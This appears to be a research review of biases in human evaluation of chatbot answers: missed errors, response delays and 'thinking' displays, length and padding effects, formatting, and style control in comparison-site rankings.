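Specialists are good at noticing errors that contradict what they already know. All ten domain experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) pointed out incorrect answers to questions about research without prompting, and a checklist of error types did not help them find notably more. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of the medical AI system AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses, and the researchers found that cardiologists supervising the system usually identified them. Both studies may still have included errors that every reviewer missed.

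These studies suggest that experts may also miss errors in the answers they prefer. Hiring experts should still reduce the number of missed errors, especially serious errors in the experts' own fields.

### What makes an error hard to find

Time is the most obvious limit on how well raters notice errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may fall back on superficial features. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements and found that they tended to skip the later part of an answer, especially one they went on to reject. They therefore have a good chance of missing an error near the end of a long answer, or a strength there that might have changed their choice.

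Some errors are hard to confirm even for people who read the whole answer. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, several people independently graded 43 of the questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained faulty logic. Graders can often check a final result against a known answer, but to find a bad step they have to follow the whole argument. The test's main graders knew their own questions better than these graders did, so they would probably be more consistent.

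Raters can also be wrong about the errors they report. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) examined 108 passages that crowd workers had marked as errors in computer-generated text and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification task. A rating scheme that encourages people to report more errors may therefore collect many false reports and lead raters to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

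Users also seem more likely to go along with an AI system when its output is hard to check independently, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. It isn't clear that they can make up for this by questioning the system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who could interact with a language model answered more accurately than the model did alone.

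Reviewers catch errors much better when they already know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Even then, omissions can be hard to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong. Similarly, a rater has to know that an important warning belongs in a long, well-organised chatbot answer to notice that it is missing.

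## Do a longer wait and a "thinking" display raise ratings?

Some chatbots start to answer within a second, while reasoning models can take much longer and may show a "thinking" message while the user waits. In experiments, longer waits and "thinking" messages have improved some ratings a little, but in some settings people rate slow answers lower. Researchers have not shown that waits or "thinking" messages make people accept more wrong answers.

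### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues analysed ratings from 240 adults in the United States who regularly used AI assistants. Each person did three writing tasks with the help of GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half had creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan for an online learning platform. The rest had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to leave a marketing job and become an artist. The wait before the first word was 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same wait throughout. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor, with no message suggesting that the model was thinking.

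After the third task, participants rated the responses as a whole on 7-point scales. Average thoughtfulness was 5.76 with a 2-second wait, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. Average usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, and the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either of the others. The wait had no detectable effect on the other five ratings, including trust and clarity. Its effects were similar for creation and advice tasks.

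These effects are small. The gap in thoughtfulness is about a third of a standard deviation, and every group's average was already high. With seven ratings, there is also a fair chance that at least one would differ by luck. A strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by seven, lowering it to about 0.007. The thoughtfulness result is right at that limit (p = 0.007) and the usefulness result misses it (p = 0.028), so the evidence that waiting makes answers seem more useful is weak. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small effect on trust.

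Another weakness is that Tan and colleagues excluded 63 of the 309 people with usable records because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This limit allowed an extra 4 seconds in the 20-second group but only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, where a slightly slow connection was enough to exclude someone. The remaining groups were almost equal in size, but the people in them may have differed in ways that affected their ratings.

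The answers also varied, because participants wrote their own requests and GPT-4o replied to each one live. Random assignment should balance these differences on average, but we can't tell from one rating at the end which answers benefited from the wait. Raters often compare answers side by side, but no participant compared a fast answer with a slow one this way.

Many participants did not notice a delay. About 27% reported one in the 2-second group, 66% in the 9-second group and 82% in the 20-second group. The 140 who had noticed one then described how it affected them:

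- About 45% said that it had little or no effect.
- About 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.
- About 14% suspected a technical problem, and one person wondered whether the internet connection had dropped.
- About 14% said that the wait was acceptable if the answer was good.
- About 7% found it frustrating or distracting.

Some people gave more than one of these responses. The question asked whether the delay had influenced their view of the answers' quality, which may have encouraged them to connect the two. People's behavior changed less than their opinions. They sent about as many requests and copied text about as often however long they waited.

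### A "thinking" pane that gives no reasons

Chatbots often show text while users wait. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit they wanted to improve and with a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before the advice appeared. The pane showed an animation and a short AI-written statement of the chatbot's aims, but no reasons for the advice.

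For one group, the statement was about expertise. For example, a person who felt guilty about neglecting their parents read that the chatbot aimed to offer expert guidance based on "evidence-based strategies". For another group, the statement was about empathy, and the third group saw no pane. GPT-4o wrote the final advice from the same instructions in every group.

| Average rating | Expertise pane | Empathy pane | No pane |
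|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 71.6 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 39.2 | 49.1 | 35.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Compared with no pane, the expertise pane reliably raised the score for understanding and trust, and the empathy pane raised ratings of emotional responsiveness and warmth. The differences in competence, respect and people's wish to use the chatbot again could be due to chance.

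The score for understanding and trust combines one statement about trust with three about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The pane often showed a restatement of the person's problem followed by a promise to help with it, which may have been enough to make people feel understood. The ten-point increase is therefore weak evidence that they trusted the advice more.

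It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the text. Cox and colleagues describe the five-second pane only for the two "thinking" groups and report no matching wait for the third. If the third group received its advice sooner, the wait, the animation and the statement could each have contributed. A blank five-second pause for that group would have helped separate their effects. The two "thinking" groups waited equally long, so the wording probably explains why the chatbot seemed more emotionally responsive with the empathy pane than with the expertise pane.

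Some participants did take the pane as a sign of effort. One who saw the expertise statement wrote, "I felt like it was working for me to solve my problem." Someone in the group without a pane complained that the AI had put in "minimal effort". But the pane also led some people to expect more than they got. One was disappointed by basic advice because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Users who got a poor match on Buell and Norton's dating site reacted similarly.

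Earlier experiments with simpler displays had similar results. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief "inner" remarks, such as "That makes me sad", made a mental health chatbot seem more empathetic. Tan and colleagues cite another in which messages such as "Analyzing your request..." increased trust during a pause. These ratings of the chatbots don't show whether people became better or worse at noticing bad advice.

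### When people mark slow machines down

A delay can also make people trust an algorithm less. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven main studies with 1,928 participants. In one, 486 people imagined they were sales officers and received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. They read that some forecasts had come quickly and others slowly, then rated how accurate each one seemed on a 7-point scale.

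| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants judged a slow colleague much more accurate than a fast one, but a slow algorithm slightly less accurate than a fast one. They thought the slow algorithm had worked harder, but they did not treat its effort as a sign of accuracy. Most participants (81%) considered sales forecasts difficult for a person, and 79% considered them easy for an algorithm.

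Efendić and colleagues then tested whether the apparent difficulty of the task mattered. In two experiments with 100 people each, they described some predictions as easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, and others as very difficult, because only one or two were. Among the difficult predictions, people judged slow ones more accurate than fast ones. Among the easy predictions, they judged slow ones less accurate in one experiment, and speed made no reliable difference in the other. Difficulty does not explain everything, because slowness still helped the human colleague more than the algorithm.

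The penalty also affected choices. Participants in another experiment saw an algorithm's football predictions with response times of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three predictions and earned a small bonus for each correct one. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their picks, although speed had been assigned at random.

These participants only read about the delays, in phrases such as "after a long pause" or as a number of seconds. That may have drawn more attention to speed than a real wait would. But people can dislike real waits too. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that longer delays made virtual characters seem less competent and less engaging. Of 54 participants, 31 preferred the character that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds.

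A delay may also help people tell good advice from bad. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) slowed down an algorithm that advised people on simple visual recognition tasks. Tan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can judge slow advice to be more accurate, but the main result was different. In a thesis on the same experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) reports that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when responses were slower.

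In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own estimates with the algorithm's. People can do this when they can form their own estimate, for instance by looking at a picture. A rater who cannot check a legal or medical answer has less to think about during the wait. In Tan and colleagues' study, only 5 of the 140 people who commented on the delay said they had used the time productively.

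### What people expect of a machine

These results could be consistent if people compare the wait with how long the task seems to need. A sales forecast looks like a quick calculation for a computer, so a delay may suggest a fault. Advice on a friend's career seems to require thought, so an answer after 2 seconds may seem hasty. People are used to quick replies in conversation, so a gap of several seconds is awkward.

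If this is right, longer waits should raise ratings most for questions that raters consider hard for an AI system, and lower them for simple lookups. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, because all their tasks were open-ended. People in the studies also rated different qualities, including thoughtfulness, competence and perceived accuracy, so some of the disagreement may come from those differences rather than from people's expectations.

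Experience can change how waiting affects ratings. In another study by Efendić and colleagues, 236 people each rated 12 football predictions that were either all fast or all slow. The fast group's ratings were higher than the slow group's by 0.44 points for the first prediction and 0.78 points for the last. Tan and colleagues expect that people who get used to fast language models may stop seeing quick answers as shallow. If so, the benefit of a 9-second wait could already be smaller for people who use newer models.

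### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

The best evidence on actual votes comes from compar:IA, a French government voting site similar to Chatbot Arena. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, found that visitors favoured slower answers when the answers appeared all at once. The site's designers had expected them to favour faster ones.

In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When someone sent an opening request that a model had recently answered, the software randomly chose whether to generate a fresh answer or reuse a stored one from the same model. Fresh answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them and took a median of 4.3 seconds to finish. The designers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a software flaw shortened the pauses, and the median stored answer finished in 0.3 seconds.

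Chen and colleagues looked at 474 votes between a stored answer and a fresh one, excluding ties. The stored answer won only 22% of them. They also found 265 texts that had received such votes both as fresh answers and as stored ones. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. This is a large effect, about 200 points on the Elo scale that Wu and Aji used.

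Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The last figure is the closest these studies come to showing that delivery affects whether people judge an AI answer correct. But the labels were optional, and visitors chose them along with the vote. Chen and colleagues point out that visitors may have used them to justify a preference rather than to report an error they thought they had found.

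Part of the penalty for a stored answer seems to come from the contrast with a fresh answer still streaming beside it. Visitors gave a thumbs up to 5.6% of individual answers when both were fresh. The rate for a stored answer was 3.0 points lower when the other answer was fresh, and still 1.4 points lower even when both were stored.

Visitors may have thought an instant answer took less work. They may also have found gradual text easier to follow, or taken a sudden block of text for a stock reply. Chen and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. They suggest showing people the same streamed text and telling half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If streaming's advantage shrinks for the half who were told this, perceived effort is probably part of the reason.

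The votes come mostly from simple, repeated requests, such as questions about the capital of France. The ten most common requests account for 62% of the answers that could have been reused. The penalty also appeared for answers longer than 1,500 characters, so it is not limited to one-line replies, but it might differ for unusual or demanding questions.

Slower streaming brought no similar benefit. Chen and colleagues used days when a model's provider was congested, which slowed its answers for reasons unrelated to the request. Across 80,205 votes, they estimate that doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. When they did not account for which model appeared on the left, they found a loss of about 5 points. Slower answers therefore seem unlikely to win much more often, but they could win slightly less often.

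People were also less likely to continue a conversation after a long wait. When answers took twice as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. This effect can't show up in votes between two equally slow answers, because the delay gives neither an advantage.

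All of this is consistent with the study by Tan and colleagues, which delayed only the first word. On compar:IA, the two answers appear together once both models have started, so a voter never sees one begin long before the other. People may also consider an answer more thoughtful without preferring it. It is therefore still unclear whether an unequal wait for the first word changes a side-by-side vote.

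### Unequal speed in rating tools and training data

compar:IA holds back the first answer until the second is ready, so both start appearing at the same time. Each answer then streams at its own speed, with a loading symbol until it is finished. A reasoning model's trace appears in a panel above its answer. The models therefore still differ in how long they take to finish and how much visible "thinking" they show.

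Chen and colleagues could do their analysis because the site publishes how long each answer took and whether it came from storage. They recommend that comparison sites either show all answers under the same conditions or record the differences and adjust for them. Style control corrects rankings for length and formatting, but not for the effects of waiting or streaming.

Without a rule like compar:IA's, waits can differ a lot. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports tests of a tool that lets researchers add a chatbot to an online survey. With streaming, the median wait for the first text ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds across setups. In the worst setup, one reply in twenty took more than 20 seconds to start. The wait depended mainly on the model and its provider, so people who compare two models live may also be comparing the speed of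 two companies' servers.

A ranking meant to measure the whole service can reasonably include speed, but differences in speed and display confound a ranking meant to measure the quality of the text.

Less is known about the ratings that developers use for RLHF. If a developer prepares both answers in advance and shows them together, waiting time can't raise the rating of either. If raters chat with live models, one answer may take longer to arrive than the other. It is unclear how many training datasets come from live chats, or how many record the delays and whether the text streamed.

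A typical reward model learns from the text of the answers, without data on the wait. If delays are unrelated to what the answers contain, their effect on raters only adds noise to the training data. But slow answers may also read differently, for example because they come from a reasoning model. The reward model could then learn to favour or penalise features of the text when raters were partly reacting to the delay. Developers would need timing records to check whether this has happened.

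## Do raters favour longer answers when the length adds nothing?

People tend to choose longer AI answers, but longer answers also tend to contain more information. To measure length bias, researchers have to make an answer longer without making it better, which is hard. The experiments that come closest have mixed results. Padding raised the scores experts gave to peer reviews of scientific papers, but crowd workers who compared AI answers side by side mostly preferred the shorter version.

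### Why the link between length and preference proves little

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that people chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs in one set of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. This figure doesn't show whether the raters had a length bias, or how large it was, because it also depends on how often the longer answer was better. Raters who didn't care about length would produce it if the longer answer was better in 58% of pairs, and raters with a strong length bias could produce it if the longer answers were often worse.

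Researchers have asked the same question about school essays. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, which professional raters had scored for quality. The students' English ability and background explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%.

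The apparent bias toward long essays may instead reflect better arguments, which take space to develop. The researchers judged English ability from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own view of their writing. None of these directly measures how well a student can develop an argument.

### Longer explanations make people more confident

In an experiment on people's confidence in AI answers, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation while keeping the question and the answer the same. Each of the 179 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions.

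The explanations came in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). Nobody saw the same question twice, and the researchers balanced the versions so that each question appeared about equally often with each one.

The shortest explanations gave no reasons, and a middle version gave a brief reason, with a median length of 24 to 34 words depending on the model. People were more confident when they saw a brief reason than when they saw none, and more confident still when they saw a long explanation. Comparing the brief and long versions is the better test of length, because both gave a reason. That comparison provides strong evidence of an effect, since the results were 25 times as likely if the extra length affected confidence as if it did not.

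But people still told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The probability that a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one (the AUC) was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, where 0.5 is chance.

The scores may be this low partly because the stated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.6. The participants also knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's choice on a multiple-choice question, their own choice was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. Specialists might get more out of a long explanation.

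The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which date from 2022 to 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes and their explanations may be better, so the effect could be larger or smaller now.

Steyvers and colleagues propose matching the wording of an explanation to the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users don't normally see. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, much better than the participants did. Under the proposal, a model would write "I am not sure" when its confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high.

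The researchers simulated matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. They did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, since people can know an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Matched wording gives people a more useful cue, but it doesn't remove the effect of length, and it still needs a trial in which people see only matched explanations.

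Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 working professionals 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a critical-thinking test and asked them directly whether the answers were correct. Seven of the answers had sound reasoning but ended with a wrong conclusion that the researchers had planted. The table gives their estimates of how often people accepted each kind of answer.

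| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 75.5% | 45.8% | 69.3% |

People accepted short wrong answers about as often as long ones, and medium-length ones less often. If longer answers simply seemed more convincing, people would have accepted wrong answers most often in the long group. But the researchers did not write the same answer at different lengths, so the errors in the medium group may just have been easier to spot. The seven wrong answers were also split among three groups, so each percentage in the bottom row rests on only a few questions. The longest answer had only 150 words, far fewer than many chatbot replies.

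### Lawyers and longer legal answers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied raters who knew their subject. The researchers used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or drafting a checklist for a share offering. The model wrote at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions raised or lowered six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

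The raters were 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. On some tasks they chose which of two answers they preferred. On others they scored each answer against a rubric, a list of specific points that legal experts had written for the task.

| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Match with the intended order (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.15 |
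| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The percentages in the first row count a tied rubric score as half a win. The gap looks much larger in the second row because that row combines all the lawyers' judgments on each task before comparing the resulting order with the intended one.

Choosing between answers seems faster and better, but the higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who only counted words would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. The lawyers, however, chose the shorter answer about a third of the time, and a larger gap in length did not make them reliably more likely to choose the longer one.

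To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one at the same quality level as before. The new version was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000.

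The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7% overall, from 74.4% to 42.8% against intermediate answers, and from 64.2% to 45.0% against good answers. The lawyers now preferred the supposedly weaker answer slightly more often than not.

The researchers used the two results to divide up the excellent answer's original lead. An answer with no advantage would win 50% of the time, so the lead was 20.3 percentage points. They assumed that it consisted of a part linked to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. Reversing the lengths should then turn L from a benefit into an equal penalty and leave Q alone:

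before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 points and Q is the remaining 7.0. On these figures, about two thirds of the lead is linked to length, and the excellent answer would win 57% of the time if both answers were equally long.

The estimates are imprecise because they depend on only 12 lawyers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. Length could therefore account for less than half of the original lead or for nearly all of it. The uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals suggest, because they do not account for the fact that several judgments concern the same task.

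The calculation also assumes that being longer helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter later hurt it, which may not be true. At typical lengths, the old version of an intermediate answer was about half as long as the excellent answer, and the new version was about one and a half times as long. A lawyer might prefer 2,000 words to 1,000 but find 3,000 tiresome. In that case, length helped the excellent answer more in the original comparisons than the calculation suggests.

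A bigger problem is that the new answers may differ in substance. A model that has to write three times as much may discuss more clauses, exceptions and risks as well as repeat itself. Suppose these additions justified 10 more percentage points for the weaker answers. The second equation becomes 50 + Q − L − 10 = 43.7, which gives 8.3 points for L and 12.0 for Q. Most of the original lead would then be due to something other than length.

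The estimate of 13.3 for L could also be too low. If the model rambled to meet the word target, the new answers were worse than the old ones apart from their length, and L should be larger. Yang and colleagues say that their split does not separate length bias from real differences in quality.

The result still weakens the case for having raters choose between answers instead of scoring them with rubrics. The estimated 57% at equal length is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. The comparison is rough because the 57% comes from fewer lawyers and only from pairs with an excellent answer, and nobody scored the lengthened answers with a rubric. The researchers add that lawyers may have chosen between answers more quickly partly because they used shortcuts, such as favouring the longer one.

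When the researchers compared two answers on a single rubric item, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. If the longer answers had mostly added points that the experts considered necessary, they should have scored clearly higher. Either much of the extra text was unnecessary, or the rubrics left out the nuance and judgment that the lawyers were rewarding.

### The case for length

A lawyer may have good reasons to prefer the longer answer. An extra paragraph can cover an exception that applies to the client, or quote the clause that lets a reader check the conclusion. If someone asks for a detailed comparison, three sentences are not enough. Raters also usually can't ask a follow-up question to get information the answer left out.

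One view is that people reward information, and longer answers tend to contain more of it. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and ordinary ones more often than concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to a single copy, and answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost.

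The experiment is weak evidence about people, though. A triple copy is very obvious padding, and subtler padding might have done better. Hu and colleagues also measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how hard a text is to predict from the request, and a text can be hard to predict without being useful. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a wordy discussion, while people preferred the concise answer.

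Length may be better evidence of quality in timed essays. Students in the study by Fleckenstein and colleagues had 30 minutes, so a longer essay could show that they wrote fluently and had more to argue. The researchers divided 1,308 essays on which two professional raters had agreed into three groups by length. Half of the longest essays had a high score, compared with 5% of the shortest. But the raters who gave these scores may have favoured length itself, so the scores cannot show that the longer essays were better.

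The same difficulty affects an experiment designed to separate length from quality. The researchers chose 45 essays so that long, medium and short ones had the same professional scores, then asked 84 trainee teachers to rate nine each from 0 to 5. The trainees gave short essays 3.11 on average, medium ones 2.78 and long ones 2.70. The penalty for length was clearest among the weakest essays.

The trainees may have been biased against long essays, perhaps because they were looking for language mistakes and longer texts contain more of them. Or the professionals may have overrated long essays. In that case, a long essay with a score of 3 would be worse than a short one with the same score, and the trainees would have been right to mark it down. Fleckenstein and colleagues find it more plausible that the professionals were at least partly right. Checking one group of AI raters against another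 also can't show which group is biased, unless there is a separate way to establish which answers are better.

How much length is useful depends on the request. The rating guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human ratings, tell raters to judge wordiness against what the user asked for. By that standard, a plain "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which people preferred short answers for simple tasks and complex explanations only for complex events. These preferences are consistent with the view that people want enough information rather than as many words as possible.

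Longer answers are often better, but a rater who has read two answers already knows what they cover and should not give the longer one extra credit for its length.

People seem to give credit for additions that explain nothing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes earlier experiments in which people preferred longer explanations and explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label. People without advanced training also preferred explanations of psychological findings that mentioned the brain, even when the brain was irrelevant. These experiments measured how good or satisfying an explanation seemed, not whether people accepted a false one.

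### Tests that add only filler

The most careful test of padding used peer reviews instead of AI answers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and lengthened them by hand. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in text from the paper's abstract and wrote out the multiple-choice ratings in words. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words.

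Next, 458 researchers who knew the general area rated one review each. They had the paper in front of them and were randomly given either the original review or the padded one. On a 7-point scale of overall quality, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. In a random pair of ratings for the same paper, one of an original and one of a padded review, the padded review scored higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly.

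The participants also rated four specific qualities on 5-point scales. Padding raised the rating for covering "all the required aspects" the most, by 0.83 points, and the rating for the reviewer's understanding of the paper the least, by 0.25. This makes sense if people take a long text as a sign that nothing is missing.

Senior reviewers were not clearly less influenced by padding. It raised the overall score by 0.39 points among the 124 participants who had overseen other reviewers at the conference, compared with 0.58 among ordinary reviewers. The filler may have had some use, because a copied abstract could save someone from looking it up. The ratings also had no consequences, so participants may have read less carefully than they would have for a real decision. But these explanations would also apply to many people who rate AI answers for pay.

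Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a similar test on AI answers and found the opposite. They had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena users, then told it to make each answer longer but change nothing else. They then had GPT-4o shorten the long version again and compared those two versions, rather than the long version and the original, because rewriting can alter a text in other ways.

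Three crowd workers compared each pair. All had passed a recruitment site's test for AI rating work, and they had to explain their choices in writing. The majority preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, which corresponds to 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. Reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. The workers' preference for shorter answers was common but not strong, since they often disagreed. The reported agreement rate implies that only about one in six of the majorities was unanimous.

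The longer answers contained some new information. In an example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and "notable reductions in cortisol levels". The longer version is also much harder to read, so the crowd workers may have been rejecting stiff prose rather than length.

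The two experiments may also disagree because of how people saw the texts. The researchers at NeurIPS each saw one review, with no shorter version for comparison. The crowd workers saw the long version beside a shorter one with nearly the same content. In the experiments by Kruger and colleagues, the stated hours of work seemed to have more influence when people compared paintings side by side. With padded text, a side-by-side comparison may instead reduce the influence of length, because people can see that the extra words add little.

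If that is right, comparisons between nearly identical answers will understate length bias in ordinary voting. Two models usually give different answers to the same request, so a voter can't easily tell which words are padding. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues had this problem, and they seemed to respond to length. But expectations could also explain the difference, because people expect a good peer review to be thorough, while a one-sentence question often needs only a short reply. The crowd workers may also have been more careful because they had to justify each choice.

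A better experiment would include both padding and useful detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with five AI judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was a longer version of the other that was mostly filler. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. The two kinds of pair together can show what a judge responds to:

| What the judge responds to | Original or padded version? | Complete or cut version? |
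|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Padded | Complete |
| Content | Original, or no preference | Complete |
| Neither | No preference | No preference |

All five AI judges could recognise the complete answers. Anthropic's Claude came closest to judging by content, choosing the complete version 96% of the time and slightly favouring the original over the padded one.

None of the experiments with people included both pairs in which the longer answer was only padded and pairs in which it added something necessary. A rater who always prefers the shorter answer would do well on a test of padding alone, but would also reject a longer answer that contains a necessary warning.

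## Do bold text, headings and lists win votes?

Voters on public comparison sites tend to favour answers with more bold text, headings and lists. These answers are also usually longer and often come from models that people prefer anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the layout matters. Several sites now adjust their rankings for length and formatting, a method called style control. This adjustment moves some models a long way up or down, but researchers have not shown that the adjusted rankings measure ability any better.

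### How the sites collect votes

Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor votes. Votes cast after the names appear do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Other sites differ in the details. On compar:IA, visitors can chat for several turns before they vote, and about a fifth of the clear wins in its French data come from pairs of models that visitors picked themselves. SEAL Showdown, a ranking by the data company Scale AI, collects votes from people who are already chatting with a model. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the software occasionally prompts them to compare that model's next reply with another model's. They can decline, but only before they see either reply.

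All these votes measure preference, not judged correctness.

Formatting is easy to measure because chatbots write it in Markdown, a simple notation that marks bold text, for example, with two asterisks on each side. Software can count the bold phrases, headings and list items in every answer and compare the counts with the votes.

### How style control works

Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each difference in style. With a and b as the two models' scores, the formula becomes:

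log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

The four z values are the differences between the answers in length, headings, list items and bold text. Each weight w measures how strongly one of these differences is linked to the vote. A computer estimates the models' scores and the weights together by finding the values that best fit the votes.

The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the research group behind Chatbot Arena, which adapted the length adjustment of Dubois and colleagues. It measures each difference relative to the total:

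z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

A gap of 20 tokens therefore matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (z is about 0.02) but a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). The group then rescaled each z so that one unit equals one standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.

The weights can be estimated separately from the scores because a model does not format every answer the same way. If models win more often when they use more bold than usual, the weight for bold goes up. If so, a model that formats heavily in almost every answer gets a lower adjusted score, because formatting helped it in almost every vote. The adjusted scores predict which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

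### Style control at Arena and Scale AI

In the 2024 votes, length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 28% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the three formatting weights were roughly two to four times as large, because they then included some of the preference for longer answers.

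The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini, whose high position had puzzled people, from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. It raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Arena's text ranking has applied style control by default since May 2025. The style weights looked "fairly stable" between April and July 2025, according to *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* by LMArena, as the site was then called. The site has also tried adding emoji and the emotional tone of answers to the controls, as described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

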